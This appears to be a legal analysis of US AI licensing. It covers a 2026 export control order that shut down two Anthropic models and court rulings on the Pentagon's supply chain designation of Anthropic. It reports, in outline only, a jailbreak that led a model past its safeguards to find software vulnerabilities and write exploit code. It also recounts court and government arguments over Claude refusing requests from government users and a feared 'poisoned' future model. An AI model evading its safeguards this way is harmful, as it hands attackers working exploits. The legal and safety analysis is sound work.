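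An agency also takes a risk if it relies only on secret evidence. In *TikTok*, the government offered classified evidence that the company could not see, but the Supreme Court decided the case on the public record. Justice Gorsuch welcomed that choice and had serious reservations about secret evidence. The Institute for Law & AI has criticised the 2026 export control order for giving the affected company "no due process", and wants Congress to replace such improvised powers.

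### When a fine must go to a jury

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "Suits at common law", roughly the kinds of case that English courts of law once heard. The Securities and Exchange Commission had fined a hedge fund manager for fraud through an in-house judge. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that he had a right to a jury, mainly because fines exist to punish. Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling could threaten more than 200 statutes.

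An AI commission that fined a developer for lying about its safety tests would face the same objection, since the charge would closely resemble fraud. It would have a stronger defence if it fined a developer for releasing a model without a licence. Courts have long recognised an exception for "public rights", and the Supreme Court has allowed agencies to impose fines under statutes with no counterpart in the common law. But in *Jarkesy* the Court told judges to treat the exception with care, so a commission that relied on it might lose.

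The U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* offers a safer way to impose fines. The FCC had ordered AT&T and Verizon to pay about $57 million and $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data. Both companies paid and then argued that they should have had a jury. In June 2026 the Court ruled against them 8–1 because the orders did not oblige them to pay. If a company refuses, the Justice Department has to sue, and a jury can consider the facts from the beginning. No interest builds up until a court orders payment, and the FCC may not hold the unpaid fine against the company in other proceedings.

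That last condition would be awkward for a licensing agency, because a developer with an unpaid fine will soon need a licence for its next model, and the commission might be tempted to refuse the licence until the developer paid. Congress would have to forbid such refusals to follow the FCC's example. The commission could still consider the conduct behind the fine, as long as the developer could dispute the facts again.

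The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) suggests another option, letting the company choose between an agency hearing and a federal court. It also notes a drawback of relying on lawsuits, which is that the Justice Department may decline to bring them. An administration could then protect a developer from a commission that wanted to enforce the law. Congress could give the commission its own power to sue.

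The FRONTIER Act already leaves enforcement of its transparency and auditing duties to the Attorney General and participating state attorneys general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Fines for disobeying an emergency order could reach $10 million a day. Even if a court required juries for all such fines, the commission could refuse or withdraw a licence without a jury, because neither action is a claim for money.

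### Which challenges could end the regime?

The table ranks the challenges by the danger they pose to the regime as a whole.

| Challenge | Chance of success | What the developer would win |
|---|---|---|
| The law requires permission but lacks clear standards, a firm deadline or prompt review | High if the court treats release as speech and rejects *Thomas* | An end to the licensing requirement, until Congress adds the safeguards |
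| The law censors content | Low for tests of mass-casualty weapons, high for tests of political views | An end to the unlawful test, or to the whole requirement if the rest cannot work without it |
| The agency imposes binding fines without a jury | High for fraud, uncertain for releasing a model without a licence | An end to in-house fines, while licensing continues |
| The agency gave no proper notice or withheld unclassified evidence | High for a licence holder, lower for a new applicant | A new decision on one licence |
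| The agency refused the licence as retaliation | Depends on proof of the official's motive | An end to one refusal |

Retaliation ranks last only because a successful claim would not void the statute. The Cato Institute (2026) considers the risk particularly high for AI, since people use it to create expressive content and officials could punish companies they disliked. In 2026 a federal judge found that Anthropic would probably succeed on its claims that the government had retaliated against it and used unfair procedures.

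*Moody* makes it harder to void a whole law on content grounds. The Supreme Court said that a challenger must compare the law's unconstitutional uses with its constitutional ones, and a licensing law that mostly stopped models from helping with weapons would have many constitutional uses. A missing deadline is an easier ground for challenging the whole law because it affects every applicant.

A developer refused a license would probably bring several of these claims at once, along with an APA claim that the commission had explained its refusal badly. Judges usually avoid a constitutional question if they can decide a case without it. When the commission first lost in court, judges would therefore be more likely to send individual refusals back for a better explanation than to end licensing, unless a developer had challenged the law before the commission refused anyone.

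## Licensing under existing law: the 2026 export control order

Most of the legal challenges described so far depend on judicial review under the APA. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence for two Anthropic models under export control law, which Congress has exempted from nearly all of the APA. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the government had never before used export controls to take a commercial AI product, rather than hardware, off the market. The order, which lasted 18 days, is the best available test of how much licensing the government can do without a new statute.

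### From release to shutdown

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, for use in defensive cybersecurity. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with hacking. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

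The government then learned that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official said the administration turned to export controls after failing to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

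At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to send either model abroad or to give any foreign national access to it, even inside the United States and even if that person worked for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. A customer later alleged in court that the government had allowed about 90 minutes to comply, as TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

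The government and Anthropic described the jailbreak differently. Rozenshtein reports David Sacks's account of the government's position in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the technique had exposed minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

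Anthropic later tried to reproduce the results on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could write the same exploit, including its less capable Haiku 4.5. This suggests that the jailbreak gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and as late as June 24 the government had not publicly explained its concern, so outsiders could not compare the two accounts. Export control law did not require the department to explain why it restricted Fable 5 but not OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which could find the same vulnerabilities. The department would have had to explain this under arbitrary-and-capricious review.

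### What Anthropic promised

Company staff and officials met almost every day after the order. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

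On June 26, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, therefore came back first, but only for users the government had approved. Fable 5 stayed unavailable until Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Anthropic restored access the next day.

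Lutnick relied partly on promises from the company. Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use of the two models, and to work with the government on how it would release current and future ones, as Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports. The department kept the right to reimpose licensing if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic published its own list of four commitments:

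- Government evaluators would get early access to any model that materially advanced capabilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards.
- The company would quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work with the government and other developers on a voluntary industry standard.

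The order covered only two models, but these commitments also apply to models Anthropic had not yet built. To impose the same duties through an ordinary rule, the department would have had to take public comments and defend the rule in court.

### The two powers in the letter

Before the 1940s, the United States restricted exports mainly during wartime or emergencies, according to a federal appeals court ruling in a case FedEx brought (D.C. Circuit, 2022). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 now provides permanent authority to control exports. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the act through the Export Administration Regulations.

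BIS usually restricts a product by publishing a rule. It can act faster by sending an is-informed letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department often uses such letters to stop chip companies from supplying particular customers in China, and that public restrictions often follow. Lutnick relied on two legal provisions to use such a letter against all foreigners.

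The first was section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which requires the Secretary to control emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The section expressly allows interim controls "by informing a person that a license is required". An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

However, the section covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Subsection (a) sets up an interagency process for identifying technologies, which must include a period for public comment. The export control statute itself imposes that duty, so the exemption from the APA does not remove it. When the law was new, Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) also read the law as requiring this interagency process. If no such process had identified the models, or a category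 that includes them, this provision would not support the order. The government could answer that an interim control would be pointless if it had to wait for public comments, but "interim" can also refer to the time between identifying a technology and finishing a detailed rule for it, which fits the wording better.

The head of BIS, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, confirmed at a House hearing in July that the order had not gone through interagency review. According to S&P Global (2026), he explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications but do not have to formally approve is-informed letters. That explanation may hold for letters in general, but it does not show that anyone had identified the technology in the way section 4817 requires.

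The second provision was section 744.22 of the export regulations, in title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) argues that the models' reported hacking abilities give that finding some factual basis, but reports no known precedent for using the section to restrict every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute, which was evaluating the models at the time, was among those who lost access.

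### Is answering a prompt an export?

Both provisions apply only to exports and similar transfers. These include sending a product abroad and releasing technology to a foreign person inside the United States. The regulations treat such a release as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. For example, a chip company that shows secret designs to a Chinese engineer in California has exported them to China under the regulations.

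The department could have been trying to control the models' weights, their answers or access to the models. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the weights fit export control law best, because they are the technology itself. A Biden administration rule, since rescinded, had put them on the control list. But a control on weights would not have justified the shutdown, because Fable 5's weights stay on Anthropic's servers and ordinary users never receive them. The control would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom might have been needed to fix the jailbreak.

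Lutnick therefore had to treat access itself as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this stretches the term considerably. BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology, and that potential access is not enough. A user who sends a prompt sees the answer but not the weights, the source code or the model's design. BIS also said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that they are still on the BIS website.

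The government's best reply is based on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough answers can transfer a model's abilities, giving someone access to the model might amount to releasing the technology bit by bit. The essay responds by comparing models with ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, the version a computer runs, but the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison helps Anthropic, though a court might find large-scale distillation a more practical threat than reverse engineering.

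Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that some of a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If a user in Toronto asked Fable 5 for working code to break into a power company's network, the answer might qualify, provided the regulations cover the hacking tool it helps to build. A redrafted contract would not qualify. An order based on this theory could have restricted certain answers, but Lutnick restricted the models and did not say which controlled items their answers might help to produce. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to defend the wider ban as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

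Rozenshtein and the essay are closer than they first appear. Rozenshtein calls the legal authority "plausible" but considers it far from clear that remote use is an export. The essay gives better reasons for doubting the order as Lutnick wrote it, though Rozenshtein's theory could support a narrower order.

Even a valid export order would be an incomplete licence, because it restricts only foreign access. Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. If developers learn to verify nationality, they could obey the next order and keep serving Americans. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, points out that foreigners can hide their location and that Americans could pass a model's answers to them.

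### Reactions in Congress

On June 18, House members asked about the order's legal basis and worldwide reach. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) calls the order "a significant new application of export control authorities". At the July hearing, Democrats objected to ad hoc enforcement and to making major policy through private letters. Republicans also had complaints about BIS, and Rep. Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before giving it more money for enforcement.

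Kessler told them that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the models' risks, and that CAISI handles such assessments. When Rep. Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The framework in President Trump's June 2 executive order is officially voluntary, but a developer that ignored it would have to consider the risk of a similar letter.

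The House had already passed the Remote Access Security Act in January, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote access to restricted American technology. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown infers from it that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. The bill is reasonable evidence of how people understood the law, but Congress may also pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. If it became law, it would settle much of the argument over cloud access, but the government would still have to show that it had lawfully restricted the model itself.

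### What courts can still review

Anthropic would have had several good arguments in an ordinary case under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). But section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export control decisions from the APA's provisions on rulemaking, hearings, licences and judicial review, with two exceptions that did not matter in the leading case. The exemption removes both arbitrary-and-capricious review and the requirement to warn a licence holder and give it a chance to comply.

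Because of this exemption, the end of *Chevron* probably matters little here. *Loper Bright* rested mainly on section 706 of the APA, which does not apply to export controls. Courts are usually left with ultra vires review, in which they decide only whether an agency has clearly exceeded its powers.

The leading case concerns a textile mill in Xinjiang, the region of China where the government has detained Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. The Commerce Department concluded that the mill's owner used forced labour and put the company on its Entity List, which cuts foreign companies off from American exports. The company disputed this and pointed out that the Act's instruction to keep such a list mentions weapons, terrorism, hostile military programmes and attacks on infrastructure, but not human rights.

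The company lost in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*. Judge Katsas (2022) explained for the D.C. Circuit that a challenger must show that the agency violated a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute, not just that it misread the law. Katsas described this test as more deferential than *Chevron*, and deferred further because the case involved foreign policy and national security. The Act lets the Secretary take "any other action as is necessary" to carry it out, unless the law prohibits that action. Since nothing clearly prohibited listing human rights abusers, this general power was enough to allow it.

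The table estimates how the main arguments against the Anthropic order would fare under each kind of review.

| Argument against the order | Ordinary APA review | Ultra vires review |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had identified the models through the required process | Strong, if true | Possible, but the government could fall back on its general power |
| Answering a prompt does not release technology | Strong | Weak, because it rests mainly on the department's own rules and opinions |
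| A worldwide ban does not match a risk from a few countries | Strong | Weak, unless a statute clearly forbids the wider ban |
| The evidence was thin, and other models could do the same | Strong | Almost hopeless, because the court would not examine the evidence |
| The models or their answers are "informational materials" | Uncertain | Uncertain, but the statute does contain a clear prohibition |

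The second row is the most damaging for Anthropic's side. Katsas doubted that ultra vires review covers an agency's breach of its own regulations, because such review exists to enforce limits set by Congress. So even if the Harvard essay is right about what "release" means in the regulations, a court might refuse to enforce that meaning. The Remote Access Security Act would be little help. In *Changji*, the company cited a bill that both houses had passed in different versions, and Katsas replied that an unenacted bill could not create a clear legal command.

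The last row refers to a rule that protects the flow of books, films and similar material across borders. The Harvard essay describes it as a limit on emergency sanctions that the export regulations lack. But section 4817 adopts it for emerging technologies by forbidding the Secretary to control anything that the sanctions law exempts. A challenger would first have to persuade a court that a model, or its output, belongs in the same category as a book. The government could still argue that the prohibition limits only section 4817 and does not affect its second ground.

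In *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, a comment on the Entity List, Moloney (2025) treats *Loper Bright* as a potential threat to BIS but expects courts to keep upholding broad national security decisions. The exemption makes that prediction more likely to be right for orders like this one. *Changji* came two years before *Loper Bright*, so a challenger could argue that courts should now defer less to an agency's reading of any statute. However, much of the deference in *Changji* came from the limits of ultra vires review and from national security, neither of which depended on *Chevron*.

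The major questions doctrine would be harder to fit into ultra vires review, because the doctrine requires an agency to point to clear authorisation, while ultra vires review requires the challenger to point to a clear prohibition. A court would have to decide which test to apply when the statute is unclear. The doctrine's role in foreign affairs is also unsettled.

Constitutional claims may be the better route because they do not depend on the APA. Anthropic could have cited *Ralls* to demand the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond, since Lutnick's letter gave no details and took effect at once. The government would say that it could not safely wait, and that it shared more in the talks that followed. If a court treated access to the models as speech, the order would also lack the safeguards *Freedman* requires, since it set no deadline for a licensing decision and did not require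 the government to go to court. Anthropic was already suing over the Pentagon's decision to designate it a supply chain risk, but it did not challenge the export order in court before Lutnick lifted it.

### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued instead. The San Jose company makes drafting and case management tools for lawyers and was building its platform on Fable 5. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On June 23 it filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in the federal district court in Washington, asked the court to cancel the order, and said it would seek an injunction while the case was pending. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential," arguing that it could never regain the competitive position it lost during a suspension.

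Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency powers act and had violated the APA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that no existing export classification covered access to a model in the cloud, and that the rule on informational materials protected Fable 5. The APA claim would have had to overcome the exemption, and the court would have had to follow *Changji* on the claim that the order exceeded the export control statute. Legion's injury was easier to prove, since it had lost a service it was paying for and could not replace its Canadian team quickly.

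No judge ruled on these arguments. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of the company's lawyers, said the dispute had been about "whether a federal agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning". Anyone who challenges a similar order will have no ruling from this case on whether answering a prompt is an export.

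## How far courts defer on national security: the two Anthropic rulings

No court ruled on the June export order, but two courts disagreed about an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found that the government had illegally punished the company. Four weeks later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the company's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain under a different statute. Both courts had to decide how far to trust the government's prediction of a danger to national security. An agency that refused to license a frontier model would often ask courts for the same trust.

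### The ultimatum and the designations

American defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. Anthropic's terms barred them from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks and attacks targets by itself. Despite these limits, the Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

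That autumn the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated.

At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting and did not call it unsafe. Amodei publicly refused on February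 26.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing his department to designate the company, and that no military contractor could do any business with it. On March 3 he signed formal designations under two laws, section 3252 of Title 10 and section 4713 of Title 41, which is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges to a section 4713 decision, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

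The department's case rested largely on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also wrote that the risk had grown as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

### California: even maximum deference was not enough

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided the first case on August 27. Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin concluded that this meant covert acts, such as planting malicious code, not an open disagreement about contract terms. The department's instructions from 2012 had described the threat as foreign intelligence services,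 terrorists and "other hostile elements".

Lin interpreted the definition herself, as *Loper Bright* requires. The department had a better claim to deference on its prediction, since it has expertise in judging supply chain risk. But Lin found that the designation failed "even according maximum deference", because the department had no "articulable basis" for suspecting that Anthropic would commit sabotage.

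Anthropic had submitted evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had installed it. The department also tested each new model before using it. The government offered no contrary evidence and stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. It relied instead on the danger that a future version might arrive "poisoned", but conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models whose workings are hard to inspect. Only the department's distrust of Anthropic set it apart. Lin reasoned that if distrust of a difficult supplier were enough, section 3252 would hardly limit the Secretary.

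The department had also skipped required steps. Hegseth had to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and tell Congress which ones he had considered. He asserted that none were available but discussed no alternatives, although the department could have removed Claude through ordinary purchasing rules. Its regulations also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead. The government called these errors harmless. Lin disagreed, because Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information.

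### When the stated reason is not the real one

Lin also found signs of pretext, meaning that the official reasons hid the real one. Courts usually accept the reasons an agency gives. An important exception is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), about a plan to add a citizenship question to the census. The Commerce Secretary said the answers would help enforce voting rights law, but the Supreme Court found that this explanation did not match the evidence of how he made his decision.

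The law allows officials to prefer an outcome from the start. In *Biden v. Texas* (2022), the Supreme Court accepted an immigration decision that an agency had spent six weeks reconsidering, even though the government already favoured the result. Michael, by contrast, wrote his memo one business day after Hegseth announced that Anthropic would be designated. The government's reasons also changed during the lawsuit. Three days before calling Anthropic a security risk, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated the company as essential to national security. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing "I think we are very close here".

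Much of the same evidence supported Anthropic's claim that the government had retaliated against it for speaking. Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same anyway, and it argued that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term would have been reason enough. Lin replied that similar restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone recording a supply chain concern, and that Hegseth had publicly accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and of using "sanctimonious rhetoric".

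Courts give the government more freedom to respond to speech by its employees and contractors than to speech by other people. Lin held that this more lenient test did not apply, because Hegseth had gone beyond choosing a supplier and told private companies not to deal with Anthropic. She added that the government would have lost under that test too.

The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on all dealings between contractors and Anthropic. It argued that his post was therefore not a real order, and so not a final agency action that a court could review. Lin rejected this argument because it would let an agency avoid review by exceeding its powers. Hegseth had written that the ban took effect immediately, and contractors had reason to fear losing business if they ignored it.

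On due process, Lin ruled that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake about its access to Claude, and the government had shown no urgency. She ruled that the company was entitled to an injunction and to have the designation set aside, but left the department free to stop buying Claude by lawful means. Anthropic lost on one main claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

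### The D.C. Circuit: what Anthropic does, not why

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, who had also written the *Changji* opinion on export controls, wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined.

Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage information technology, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how it works. Anthropic argued that Congress was concerned with hostile conduct. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling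 something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant it. Neither word required secrecy or a bad motive, so the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

On that reading, Claude's ordinary safeguards counted as evidence of a risk. The majority noted that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and that its restrictions had blocked requests from government users more than once. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation overseas. The department was therefore unsure whether the model would work when needed.

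According to CCIA, the majority gave the department "more deference" because the case involved national security assessments. The broad definition made that deference more powerful because the department only had to predict that an American company's product might refuse an order, which is much easier to believe than that the company would secretly attack the military.

The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI. It found no due process violation either, because the department had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and given the company a fair chance to contest it. Section 4713 lets an agency delay notice if national security urgently requires it to act. The department reaffirmed its decision on June 3 (Foretek, 2026,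 *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She thought Congress was targeting "nefarious actors" who use deception to subvert a system. She objected that the majority's definition makes a contractor a certain risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the department considers unreasonable. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

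Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. The majority's reading has some support in the text, since Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law said "an adversary". That change means the person need not be an adversary, but it does not settle whether "manipulate", in a list that begins with sabotage, includes openly enforcing a contract.

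### Why the courts disagreed

| | California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Key words of the statute | "An adversary" may "subvert" a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product |
| Actions under review | The section 3252 designation, Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors, and agencies' compliance with Trump's order | The section 4713 exclusion |
| Anthropic's restrictions | Open contract terms that gave no reason to suspect sabotage | Limits that might stop Claude from working as the military intended |
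| The government's prediction | Needs an articulable basis | Deserves more deference because it concerns national security |
| The government's motive | To punish public criticism | To exclude a supplier that refused an essential term |
| Notice | Required beforehand | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |

The two laws' different wording explains part of the split. A court could consistently hold that Anthropic was not an "adversary" under the first law but could "manipulate" its product under the second. However, Henderson sided with Anthropic under the second law too, so the wording did not determine the result.

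The courts also considered different evidence and different government actions. Lin admitted as evidence of pretext a friendly email from Michael that was outside the department's official record. She was also reviewing Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, which went far beyond any military need and made a punitive motive easier to see. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion.

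Even so, the judges gave similar facts very different weight. In California the government repeatedly cited Claude's refusal of some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had quickly worked to fix the problem. An Anthropic employee had also questioned Claude's use in the military operation, but Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. Lin saw no sign of sabotage in this, while the D.C. majority treated such episodes as good reasons to doubt that Claude would be dependable.

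The judges' views of deference explain the difference between the rulings better than the formal standard of review, which explains little because Anthropic argued in both courts that the department's decision was arbitrary, outside the statute and unconstitutional. Lin wanted some evidence of the predicted danger before she would defer, while the D.C. majority let the department treat its own uncertainty as a danger. The best argument for the majority is that judges cannot easily tell how a model will behave in a war, and a mistake could kill soldiers. But if uncertainty is enough to justify deference, the government can make much the same claim about almost any AI developer it dislikes.

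Before either ruling, Tuli (2026) argued in *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* that courts should separate genuine national security judgements from pretextual ones. That would be a sensible way to limit deference. A technical assessment that experts completed before the decision would deserve much more weight than a memo that a contract negotiator wrote after the Secretary announced it.

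### Rehearing and appeal

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In the petition, Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's.

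The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive. That is a small sample, and full appeals courts rarely rehear cases.

In August, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling. The government had already appealed her temporary order from March, but the Ninth Circuit put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the two appeals courts disagree, the Supreme Court may be more likely to step in, although it could let both decisions stand because they concern different statutes.

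For now, Lin's ruling for Anthropic does not return Claude to the Pentagon's supply chain, because the D.C. Circuit left the section 4713 designation in place. That designation was the broader of the two, according to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*.

### What carries over to licensing

A developer can still sell a model to other customers if the government refuses to buy it, but not if the government refuses to license it. A licensing agency therefore could not rely on the freedom that courts give the government as a customer. Lin's reasons for applying the ordinary retaliation test would apply even more clearly to a licence.

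The D.C. Circuit's answer on retaliation also fits purchasing better than licensing, because a customer can insist on contract terms. But a licensing agency could attach conditions to a licence and then say it denied the licence because the developer rejected them. If an AI commission demanded that developers remove limits on military use, a developer that had criticized the government and refused the demand might have trouble proving that the commission was punishing its speech. Its best reply might be that Congress had not authorized the condition.

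Deference to predictions carries over more easily. If a commission refused a licence because, in tests, a model had helped novices plan a biological attack, it would have the kind of evidence that Lin found missing. If it refused because it did not trust the developer's leaders, it would probably lose before Lin but might win in the D.C. Circuit if the statute was broad enough. The outcome could therefore depend on where Congress sends lawsuits. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, challenges to emergency orders go to the federal district court in Washington, which has to follow the D.C. Circuit's precedents.

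The government might also cite the Anthropic case against a developer that asked a court to suspend a license refusal during its lawsuit. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the section 4713 designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military gets AI during a war. That comparison would be less persuasive if a commission blocked a commercial release in peacetime, and the loss would also fall on the model's potential users.

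A court could set aside a licence refusal under the APA for pretext, but few developers could prove pretext as easily as Anthropic did. Hegseth announced the result publicly, and the department produced its reasons afterwards. A more careful agency could spend several weeks writing a report and keep its hostility private. Pretext alone would probably not be enough where Congress has exempted the decision from the APA, as with the June export order.

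A developer that won a case against a licensing agency on procedural grounds might still have to keep its model off the market until the agency decided again. In *Hesai*, decided in August 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Pentagon should have notified a company before listing it as a Chinese military company, but it left the company on the list while the department corrected the error.

The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" could also expose developers to conflicting demands. A licensing agency would probably require models to refuse dangerous requests, but the Pentagon could treat some of those refusals as a supply chain risk. A developer might then have to build one version to meet its licence terms and another for the military, or give up its defence work. Congress could avoid this by stating that safeguards required by a licence do not count as a supply chain risk.

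## Pressure without a formal decision

Anthropic could sue the Pentagon because Secretary Hegseth had signed two designations. But officials often get what they want from a company without signing anything. An agency that controls something the company needs tells the company what it would like, and the company gives in because a lawsuit would hurt it more than complying.

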